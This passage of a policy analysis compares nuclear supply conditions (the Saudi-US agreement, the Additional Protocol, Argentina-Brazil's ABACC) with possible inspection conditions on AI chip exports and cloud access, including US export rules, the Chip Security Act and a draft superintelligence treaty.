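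If inspectors at a joint enrichment plant found uranium particles that did not match its records, they could enter any other building on the site with two hours' notice, a power inspectors lacked at Tuwaitha in Iraq. But if the evidence pointed to a centrifuge workshop fifty kilometres away, where Saudi engineers worked alone, the bilateral agreement would entitle them only to a consultation. Under the protocol, they could ask to visit the workshop.

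The agreement's requirement that enrichment take place at a covered site applies only to enrichment under Saudi Arabia's deal with the United States. An independent plant, built after the reported ten-year wait, would presumably fall outside the extra measures. Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards agreement would still apply there, as the same type of agreement did in Iraq.

The Arms Control Association concludes that the Saudi arrangement is not enough to give assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear activities, and thinks the United States is weakening the 2011 suppliers' rule. The United States could argue that the arrangement, if the Board approves it, falls under the rule's exception for "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". But the exception applies "pending this", which suggests a temporary measure for a country on its way to a protocol, and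 Saudi Arabia has not promised to adopt one. The United States has not yet broken the rule, because it has not transferred any enrichment technology.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, has judged the terms more favorably. In September he said that for sensitive activities such as enrichment the IAEA would have powers "very, very similar" to those in an Additional Protocol (Murphy 2026). In November he called the terms "a very satisfactory outcome" for "the specific agreement we have", according to The Jerusalem Post. He added that the protocol obviously provides more access and that Saudi Arabia might have one in the future. Grossi was running for UN secretary-general at the time and needed the United States at least to accept his candidacy.

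That is a reason for some caution about his praise, though he and the critics can both be right. Grossi was assessing inspection of the joint programme, for which the terms are good, while the critics were asking about the rest of the country. Grossi's latest report on Iran supports the critics. Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) quotes it as finding that, without the protocol there, the IAEA cannot give "credible assurance" that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material. Iran has a long record of concealment and Saudi Arabia does not, but the legal limit on inspectors is much the same in both countries.

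### Congress and the deadline

Under American law, the agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless Congress blocks it. The administration submitted it on 24 August. House Democrats had introduced a resolution of disapproval by 17 September (Zengerle 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*), and Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced one on 15 October.

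On 1 December the two senators said they expected a vote on the resolution to block the agreement late that week or early the next. The resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers, which Republicans control until January, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). If it did pass, President Trump could veto it, and an override needs two-thirds of each chamber. The Arms Control Association expected that the agreement could take effect in the week after 2 December.

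The senators promised to keep trying to stop the deal or add restrictions after Democrats take control of Congress. Congress could pass a separate law making exports to Saudi Arabia conditional on the protocol, as it once attached non-proliferation conditions to exports to China. Such a law would probably need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority, so restoring the condition will be harder than dropping it was.

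### When does a buyer accept inspection?

A simple test helps to explain why the same condition worked on one Gulf state and failed on another. Let V be the value to the buyer of the supplier's offer, A the value of the best alternative that does not require inspection, and C the cost the buyer places on being inspected. The buyer accepts when

V − A > C

For the buyer, the protocol's drawbacks include paperwork, visits, lost secrecy, wounded pride and, if it wants to keep a weapons option open, more difficulty doing so. Instead of accepting the protocol, the buyer might find another seller, build its own version or do without. The table gives four invented cases for a country that wants two reactors, in billions of dollars of benefit to the buyer.

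| Case | Offer with inspection (V) | Best alternative without it (A) | Gain (V − A) | Cost of inspection (C) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer has little to hide | 12 | 9 | 3 | 2 | Accept |
| The buyer values secrecy | 12 | 9 | 3 | 5 | Refuse |
| A rival cuts its price | 12 | 11 | 1 | 2 | Refuse |
| Every seller requires inspection | 12 | 0 | 12 | 5 | Accept |

The buyer who values secrecy accepts inspection only if no supplier will sell without it. To win the buyer's acceptance alone, the first supplier would have to improve its offer by more than $2 billion. Agreement among suppliers can therefore do more than a generous discount to get a buyer to accept inspection.

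The alternative can also be the same supplier at a later date. Suppose the buyer who values secrecy faces united sellers but expects one of them to drop the condition in a few years. If the delay reduces the value of the reactors from 12 to 10, accepting now gains the buyer only 2, which is less than 5, so it waits.

### The two Gulf outcomes

The UAE probably gave up little by accepting inspection, and it gained considerably more from American cooperation. It had no nuclear industry to expose, and in a policy paper of April 2008 it had already renounced enrichment and promised to conclude an Additional Protocol. A South Korean company was the main builder of its reactors, but their design drew on American technology, so the sale depended on Washington.

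But the 2008 paper also makes the UAE weak evidence that conditional supply works, because the country may have wanted the protocol anyway, to reassure other countries about a new programme in a tense region. In that case the agreement made an existing promise binding, which is useful, but the United States didn't have to change the UAE's mind. Public documents record the policy but not the private discussions behind it, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of an American agreement shaped the paper.

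Saudi Arabia had several possible sellers. In May 2022 it invited bids for two large reactors, and by July 2024 it had reportedly approved bidders from China, France, South Korea and Russia. But it has extended the bidding process several times since first approaching companies in 2017, so it may not have seen these offers as equivalent to an American deal. American security guarantees and arms sales may have been part of that deal's appeal.

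Saudi Arabia's reasons for resisting the protocol are less clear. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". Carlson argues that no country has a legitimate reason to refuse the protocol, and that asking for weaker safeguards suggests a wish to keep nuclear options open. That suspicion is reasonable, though the Arms Control Association finds no evidence that Saudi Arabia has violated the NPT. The kingdom could also have been defending its sovereignty, or withholding a concession it hoped to trade for something else.

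The test cannot separate these motives. A refusal shows only that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed what the deal offered over the alternatives, and one of Saudi Arabia's alternatives was to wait for Washington to give in. A government that found the protocol mildly annoying might have waited just as long as one that planned to build a bomb. The United States did give in, so waiting turned out to be the right choice for either government.

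### What made the condition hold

The condition held best where suppliers agreed. They mostly agreed on enrichment. Neither Russia nor China had supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and FDD adds that there is no public evidence that either offered it. Suppliers did not agree on reactors, so a country that wanted one without the protocol could find a seller.

This makes the American decision on enrichment harder to justify. The administration's proliferation assessment cited the aim of drawing Saudi Arabia towards American suppliers and away from Chinese or Russian ones. The three countries were competing to supply reactors, but on enrichment the United States may have undercut a group of suppliers that was still united. FDD warns that Russia and China may now add enrichment to their own offers.

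Fear of a rival also changes what the supplier will risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sale is worth $10 billion to the supplier and that the buyer has a 20% chance of accepting the protocol if the supplier insists. Insisting is then worth $2 billion on average. Selling without the protocol is worth $10 billion, minus whatever harm the supplier expects from a less closely inspected programme. The supplier therefore gains by insisting only if it expects that harm to exceed $8 billion.

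If there is also a 75% chance that a rival will sell without inspection when the buyer walks away, the harm, H, will happen 60% of the time even if the first supplier insists. In billions of dollars, insisting is then worth 2 − 0.6H and giving in is worth 10 − H, so insisting is worthwhile only if H exceeds $20 billion. A supplier that cares about inspection as much as before can still stop insisting on it, because it no longer believes that refusing will prevent the harm. Buyers therefore have good reason to advertise their other offers, including ones they would never take.

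A supplier that wants inspection for its own sake can hold out longer for the protocol. Australia could do so because it had few sales to lose. The United States had more to lose with Saudi Arabia, and President Trump had other priorities. The day after the agreement was complete, he announced that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such requirement, but the announcement suggests that he was willing to risk the sale for recognition of Israel but not for the protocol.

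Giving in to one buyer also weakens the condition for others. The UAE, which was promised equal treatment, can now ask to reopen its ban on enrichment. Iran, which says it will not be singled out for restrictions, has a new argument against the protocol, as the Arms Control Association points out. A supplier that considers only the current sale will overlook these effects and give up the condition too readily.

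## Could chips and cloud access be sold only to those who accept inspection?

The countries that supply advanced AI chips could probably refuse to sell them to anyone who won't accept inspection. No American export rule in force in December 2026 appears to set that condition. The rules are meant to keep chips away from China and a few other countries, and they put few limits on what an approved buyer trains.

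Making sales conditional on inspection puts pressure on countries that buy chips or cloud access. Even if well enforced, the condition would not reach the largest user of the chips, the United States, which has most of the known compute and is the main seller.

### From the factory to the cloud

Companies in several countries contribute to every advanced AI chip. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the only machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. Chip manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, use these machines alongside American and Japanese equipment. Nvidia and other mostly American companies design the chips, and South Korean firms make much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft buy chips in bulk and rent out time on them.

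| Stage | Home of the main suppliers | What they could demand | How a buyer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | That the factory register every AI chip it makes | Use older machines or develop new ones |
| Manufacturing | Taiwan, South Korea | That inspectors see serial numbers and sales records | Order from a Chinese factory |
| Design and sale | United States | That inspectors may enter the data centre where the chips go | Buy Chinese or smuggled chips |
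| Cloud services | United States, China | That customers identify themselves and declare large training runs | Rent elsewhere or buy chips |

The US government's "foreign direct product rule" applies American export law to chips that factories abroad make with American technology or equipment. The government kept the rule's worldwide scope when it revised its chip rules in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Washington could therefore attach an inspection condition to most of TSMC's AI chips without Taiwan's consent, though the condition would be easier to enforce with Taiwan's help.

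A condition on sales of chipmaking equipment would be hard to evade because nobody outside the Netherlands sells a substitute for ASML's best machines. But it would work slowly, since factories can keep using the machines they have, whereas a cloud company could apply a new condition to the next customer who logs in.

### Two American programmes that offered access on terms

In 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, created an authorisation that let "trusted end users" with data centres abroad receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. Operators had to meet security requirements and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Such a review resembles a nuclear inspection more than anything in the later rules does, but the officials would have checked that the operator protected the chips and kept them from restricted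 users.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was more ambitious, applying the equivalent of nuclear supply conditionality to almost everyone. It set up tiered licensing for the whole world and covered the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to work. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to give large clusters of chips and the best American models to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

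The rule lasted four months. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The government formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the export category for model weights. Some of the countries that objected would have to help enforce any future inspection condition.

### What buyers must accept now

The longest list of conditions applies to China. Since 15 January 2026, officials have considered licences case by case for Nvidia's H200 chip and others of similar or lower performance, where previously they presumed they would refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out what an exporter must certify, including the following:

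- The total computing performance sold to China in that type of chip is no more than half of what American customers have received.
- No military user will have the chips or reach them remotely.
- The buyer screens its cloud customers, and the exporter gives the government a list of those from China and seven other places.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.
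- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

The last of these comes closest to controlling training. It restricts who may receive a finished model, but nobody has to declare how large the training run was or what the model can do. The Bureau also promises to check the certifications routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate". That could include visits, though their purpose would be to confirm the buyer's paperwork and security. The laboratory tests likewise cover only the chip's own performance.

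With these conditions, Washington asked for protection against military use and for American customers to be served first, in exchange for something Chinese companies wanted. It could also have asked for inspection of large training runs in the same document.

The terms for the Gulf depend much more on who the buyer is. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. In July 2026 the department loosened its rules for the UAE. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the country's government agencies, including its armed forces, and eight American companies operating there, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI,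 can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence.

G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same privilege only until 6 April 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. Other companies can ask to join the list, and officials consider their "compliance capabilities and track record". An American export control officer in the UAE works with local authorities to prevent diversion (passing the chips on to users or places the licence doesn't allow).

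The UAE accepted the Additional Protocol as part of its nuclear deal with Washington, but its chip deal does not require it to open AI training to comparable inspection. Requiring a company to become American gives the US government more legal power over that company's records, but it gives no assurance to a third country worried about what the UAE or the United States is training.

### The cloud rule of November 2026

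For years Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this to an official opinion from 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Since November 2023, Chinese companies' foreign branches have needed a licence to receive advanced chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. But they could still rent computing power from someone else's data centre, for example in Malaysia.

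A rule that took effect on 19 November narrows this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

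"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, and 12 million units is about 760 H100s. At the efficiency assumed in the earlier worked example, these chips would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold.

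The rule adds together data centres that operate as one over a network. If a company rented just under the limit from each of ten centres, it would probably have to connect them this way to train a single model across all ten, so the rentals would be counted together. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips are delivered needs a licence then, even if it bought the chips from someone else. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

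The same rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the sale.

In practice, large cloud companies now have to find out who owns their customers, but they have no general duty to identify everyone who rents AI chips. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The government would have received regular information about training, though from cloud companies rather than inspectors. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement a year later, and the proposal seems never to have become a final rule.

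### Knowing where a chip is

Congress is considering a law that could put auditors inside some foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for showing whether anyone has diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and signals from the chip as possible mechanisms.

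A location signal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is more than twice as far away. A slow reply, however, could mean that the chip was smuggled or just that the network is congested.

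The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking, but Nvidia has not confirmed this. Foster has an interest in the bill passing, though the industry has at least as strong an interest in calling the tracking infeasible, and the timing method needs no new physics.

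*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, points out a weakness in the text that a House committee approved in March. The bill allows "periodic" on-site audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced. An operator who knows the date can borrow chips to fill the empty racks. The Additional Protocol's short-notice visits address a similar problem. Audits are also only one of several options in the bill, and the Commerce Department would have a year after the law passes to require any of them.

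The Chip Security Act could soon become law, because negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Members of the Senate Banking Committee also want the defence bill to include a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, backed that group on 3 December 2026, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

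If the bill passes, an auditor could confirm that 5,000 chips sold to a data centre in Jakarta are still there. The auditor would have no reason to ask what the chips were computing, and the operator could be training anything. But an AI inspectorate would need the same count before it could check how the chips were used, so some of its work would already be done under the location rules. The rules would also get operators used to visits from auditors. The bill doesn't attempt the further step of opening logs and re-running samples of training, which is the step that threatens commercial secrets.

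### Certifying a whole country

One proposal would make trade depend on how well a country regulates AI. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues set it out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) and call it jurisdictional certification. It has four parts:

1. States create an international AI organisation, which agrees minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each state's laws and regulators meet those standards. It certifies the state, and leaves individual companies to the state's own regulator.
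3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified ones.
4. They can also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified states.

A state might have to adopt both trade bans to be certified. Each new member would then add to the pressure on non-members by restricting trade with them.

The proposal is modeled on practices in aviation and banking. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States separately restricts flights from countries whose oversight it finds inadequate. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks become wary of doing business there. Governments often change their laws to get off these lists, although no treaty obliges them to. This is fairly good evidence that a trade penalty can spread a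 standard even to countries that dislike it.

An uncertified country could become certified by passing a law and funding a regulator. Under the American rule of November, by contrast, a company headquartered in China is subject to the licence requirement however well it behaves.

Whether the proposal would open AI training to inspection depends entirely on the standards. They might require each national regulator to inspect large training runs, or only to collect safety reports from companies. Foreign officials would mostly audit the regulator, which would protect commercial secrets and should make the scheme easier to accept. But the scheme has the same weakness that Iraq exposed, because a government could run an excellent regulator for everything except a secret project. The proposal also excludes military AI.

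Ordinary companies now use AI for accounts, customer service and design, so customs officers enforcing the import ban would struggle to find goods with no AI in their supply chain. States would probably have to limit the ban to products such as AI services or software, which would weaken the penalty.

### Outsiders in a treaty to stop superintelligence

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes much further. It accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone. The draft treaty is meant as an illustration, and its annotations disclaim expertise in international law.

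Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous on-site verification, with cameras, power measurements and repeated samples of the declared work. The November rule's threshold for Chinese customers is about 47 times higher than this 16-H100 limit. Members could buy chips from each other with a presumption of approval, and an international agency would track every transfer.

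The agency would presume that any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members should be refused. Members would need its permission to sell non-members even ordinary advanced processors. Only members could own or run AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence without supervision. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable.

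These provisions are a strict version of conditional supply. Unlike any current American rule, they make access to chips conditional on inspection of training. But the draft also allows "protective actions" against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, members should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

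The justification is that a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. If that is right, allowing a few holdouts, as the nuclear system does, would be reckless. Certification assumes that the world can tolerate some outsiders as long as they are penalised for staying out. That is plausible for biased hiring software, but much less so for a technology that could end civilisation.

The draft treaty's threat of force could work against inspection. Iran has cited the threat of attack as a reason to delay inspections, and a country deciding whether to declare its data centres under the treaty would have the same worry. The threat also raises legal problems. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack. Treaty law also voids agreements that a state signs under an unlawful threat of force.

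### A buyer with three choices

The test from the nuclear cases can be applied to AI. A buyer accepts inspection only if the offer, minus the cost of inspection, is worth more than the best alternative without inspection. Suppose a government wants compute for five years. All the figures are invented and show benefit in billions of dollars.

American chips with inspection are worth 10 to the government, minus 3 for lost secrecy and inconvenience. Chinese chips without inspection are worth 6, because they are slower and the government's engineers know the software less well. Rented cloud capacity is worth 9 if service continues and 4 if the provider cuts it off. The government puts the chance of a cutoff at 30%, so the expected value is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5.

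| Situation | Best alternative without inspection | Gain from inspected chips | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies require no inspection | Cloud capacity, 7.5 | 2.5 | Refuse |
| Cloud companies require it too | Chinese chips, 6 | 4 | Accept |
| Cloud companies require it, but Chinese chips improve | Chinese chips, 8 | 2 | Refuse |
| Cloud companies require it, but smugglers sell American chips | Smuggled chips, 7.5 | 2.5 | Refuse |

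Requiring inspection only for chip sales fails because a buyer can rent computing power in the cloud instead. Extending the requirement to cloud access works only while Chinese chips are clearly worse and smuggling is hard. Rules against chip diversion would therefore help by making the alternatives to accepting inspection less attractive, even though they don't open training to inspection.

The import ban in jurisdictional certification would add a penalty for refusing inspection. If Chinese chips are worth 8 and refusing also loses the country exports worth 2, the gain from accepting rises from 2 to 4, so the government accepts.

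Few governments would bear the full burden of inspection, though. Most countries train no models near the frontier, so they would have little to hide and inspectors would rarely have reason to visit. Many states that accepted the Additional Protocol were in a similar position, since they had no nuclear industry. The burden would be heaviest for governments with serious AI programmes of their own, and those governments are also more likely to have other sources of compute.

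### How good are the alternatives?

Chinese chips were scarce for foreign buyers when American officials last gave a clear public estimate. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Nvidia, by comparison, sells millions. Huawei has had eighteen months to expand since then, so the figure is a poor guide to 2026. But a country looking for an uninspected supplier would still compete with Chinese AI companies for Chinese chips, and Beijing would probably supply its own companies first unless it wanted to win over a particular government.

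Smuggling may have supplied China with nearly as many AI chips as Huawei produced. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so the comparison with Huawei's output is only rough.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

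Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia began investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips after Megaspeed blocked some of its attempts to inspect shipments. Nvidia has found no proof, and the Justice Department is also investigating. A supplier can refuse the next order from a customer that blocks inspections, but it has no equivalent of the IAEA's Board of Governors to report the customer to. If inspection is to be a condition of sale, the government that licenses the export should probably hold the right to inspect, so that refusing a visit breaches the licence.

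Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also weaken suppliers' bargaining position. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their strong models. A government that mainly wants a capable assistant for its civil service can run one of these on a modest number of chips without ever training a large model. It then has less reason to accept conditions in exchange for access to a big American cluster, and nobody can withdraw a model it has already copied.

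Inspectors are looking for large training runs and this government isn't doing one, so its case matters less for an AI inspection norm. A state that takes an open model and trains it further is a harder case. This extra training needs much less compute than building the model from scratch, and the draft treaty sets a separate limit for it of 10²³ operations, a tenth of its general limit. A supplier that required inspection only for very large chip orders would miss such a project.

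### Denial and the case for a coalition

Huang has long argued that refusing to sell chips to China helps Chinese chipmakers. In May 2025 he called American export controls a failure and said they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but his argument is sound, if incomplete. Chinese AI companies that can't buy American chips have to buy Huawei's, and Huawei uses the revenue to develop better ones, so the alternative in the buyer's test becomes more valuable every year.

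However, China's government was already spending heavily on domestic chipmaking before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, and it would hardly have stopped if Nvidia had kept selling. The restrictions probably sped up this effort but aren't its main cause. They also slow China down for as long as its factories can't match TSMC. Someone who expects the next two or three years to be decisive could reasonably accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2032 in exchange for that delay.

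The more serious objection is that a country gains nothing by opening its data centres to inspection if suppliers will refuse to sell to it anyway. Scott told the hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". A supplier can consistently hold that China should get no compute at all, but it then has nothing to offer in exchange for inspection. The H200 licences show that Washington doesn't always take that position.

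The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could agree to sell chips, memory and chipmaking equipment only to buyers who accept the same inspection of large training runs. This would be a better offer than each could make alone, because every buyer would know how to qualify and none could get easier terms from another supplier in the group. The Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 after American pressure, so cooperation at that stage of the supply chain is realistic.

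The nuclear record suggests that making inspection a condition of sale would work better for chipmaking equipment than for finished chips. Chipmaking equipment resembles enrichment technology, on which suppliers stayed united. Finished chips look more like reactors, with China in Russia's role as the supplier that could sell without the condition. However, Russia could build enough reactors to meet foreign demand, while China may not yet have enough chips to spare.

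A coalition would also need to stop its own members from weakening its terms. If a large majority could set those terms, no single member could force an exception the way Brazil did in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the United States would then have to accept that it could lose a vote on its own exports, which seems unlikely under a government that ended the AI Diffusion Rule and gave the UAE a rule of its own. China would presumably want inspectors in American data centres before accepting any in its own, and no condition on sales can bring that about.

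On balance, the coalition has the better argument for chipmaking equipment and the most advanced chips, because buyers have only poor alternatives. Chinese factories can already come close to the performance of older chips, so requiring inspection for those would mostly shift sales to Chinese suppliers.

### Renting and owning

A supplier has more control over a chip it rents out than over one it has sold. The cloud company owns the machine, keeps the billing records and can stop the work. At the efficiency used earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 rented chips takes 29 days. If the company notices after a week that the customer has broken the terms, it can end the run with about a quarter of the work done. If the customer owned the chips, the supplier could only complain or refuse to sell more.

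Cloud access would also be easier to inspect. If the data centre is in the supplier's own country, inspectors can check the logs and meters without needing permission from the customer's government. That makes cloud access a natural place to start. A cloud company could serve ordinary customers as it does now and ask for a declaration only above, say, 10²⁴ operations, with an independent auditor checking a sample.

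Customers also understand this control, so a government might pay more for chips it can keep. In the example above, the 30% risk of losing access took $1.5 billion off the value of renting. A provider that cut off customers for political reasons would raise that risk for everyone and lead more of them to buy hardware. It would help to write down in advance which violations end the service and to let someone other than the provider's government decide whether one has occurred.

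Exporters could reserve a right to demand delivered chips back after a violation, as the United States does in its nuclear agreements, though collecting 20,000 chips from an unwilling government would be hard. Threatening to withhold future sales is probably more useful. A reactor can run for sixty years on fuel from several suppliers, whereas AI chips fall behind within a few years, so a buyer who wants to keep up has to keep returning to the supplier. The November rule already relies on this, since its threat to existing data centres is that they will not get more chips. The threat weakens as rival suppliers catch up.

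Cutting off chips or cloud access does not recover a model that has already been trained. A cloud customer who has downloaded the weights can run them on other machines after losing the account. To enforce an inspection condition, cloud companies would have to check a large training run before it finished and hold the weights until the auditor was done.

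## Can regional or bilateral inspection replace a universal rule?

A regional or bilateral inspectorate can check declared sites well, but it is a poor replacement for a universal rule if nobody outside the region can look for undeclared ones. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s, and they treat this as a reason they don't need the Additional Protocol. European Union members also have a regional inspectorate, Euratom, but they accepted the protocol as well. An AI inspection agreement between the United States and China would cover far more compute than one between any other two countries, but the rest of the world would have little reason to rely on it unless a third party could check the results.

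### Two neighbours who inspect each other

Under military rule, Argentina and Brazil both developed ways to enrich uranium outside full international inspection, and each worried about what the other was doing. Both also rejected the NPT. Luers's *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone* says they saw the treaty as a double standard that restricted other countries' access to nuclear technology.

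Argentina and Brazil built trust in stages. A timeline from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, begins with a cooperation agreement in 1980. In 1987 a Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and the next year an Argentine delegation visited Brazil's centrifuge plant at Aramar. Scientists from the two countries designed a system of mutual inspection. In July 1991 their governments, by then civilian, signed a treaty to set it up, and the treaty took effect five months later.

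Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear plants through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. The agency has had about ten core technical staff and some 100 inspectors on loan from the two governments.

Suppose a Brazilian enrichment plant sends a batch of uranium to a fuel factory. Brazil reports the change in the plant's stock to ABACC, which must pass the report to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. Argentine inspectors later visit the plant for ABACC. They compare the plant's records with Brazil's reports, count and measure the containers, check seals and cameras, and take samples. ABACC evaluates the inspectors' report and sends the result to the Brazilian authorities. If ABACC finds a serious discrepancy, it can order a special inspection.

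The IAEA takes part through a four-party agreement with Argentina, Brazil and ABACC, signed in December 1991. The agreement has served as both countries' comprehensive safeguards agreement since they joined the NPT later in the decade. The Centre for International Law's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) requires the IAEA to include "independent measurements and observations" when it verifies ABACC's findings. The two agencies often inspect together and share equipment, then draw separate conclusions.

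### Short notice at declared plants

The table compares what the four-party agreement and the Additional Protocol allow the IAEA to do.

| | Four-party agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Routine access | Agreed points in declared plants, and their records | Adds no routine access, but allows visits to many more places |
| Notice | 24 hours at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, a week at most others; some visits unannounced | Normally 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on the site |
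| Another building on the same site | A special inspection, after consultation | Inspectors can ask to see it that day |
| A place in no declaration | A special inspection, with the agreement of the state and ABACC | The IAEA can name the place and ask to take samples there |
| Centrifuge workshops without nuclear material | No regular declaration | The state declares them, and inspectors may visit to resolve a question |

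In 2012 Hibbs reported that Argentine officials had privately told foreign counterparts that Brazil's resistance to the protocol troubled them because ABACC, unlike the protocol, did not provide for short-notice inspections. The Argentines were generally confident that Brazil would not seek nuclear weapons, but thought the protocol would give them more assurance.

The complaint about notice needs some qualification, because some inspections are unannounced. By the spring of 2025, ABACC had carried out more than 3,600 inspections, of which over 350, or about one in ten, were unannounced, according to its *General Statement of the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control* (2025). The four-party agreement also lets the IAEA make some of its routine visits without warning.

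But unannounced routine visits still take inspectors only to declared plants, the limit that Iraq exploited. So the Argentine officials were right that they would learn more under the protocol, though limits on where inspectors can go leave a larger gap than limits on how soon they can get there.

### Is a second inspectorate enough?

Brazil and Argentina make a reasonable case for their system. Brazil (2026) told the NPT review conference in May that bilateral and multilateral inspections reinforce one another, and pointed to the IAEA's consistent finding that no declared nuclear material had gone missing. It said new safeguards should take account of arrangements that "already provide credible assurances", and that the comprehensive agreement is the standard the NPT requires. Argentina (2026) told the same conference that ABACC's system is more demanding than the treaty's inspection requirement.

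Argentina is right about this. Most countries have one set of international inspectors, but Argentina and Brazil also have a second, made up of people from the neighboring country who know the industry and have a personal stake in what they find. A Brazilian plant manager who wanted to falsify the accounts would have to deceive both sets of inspectors.

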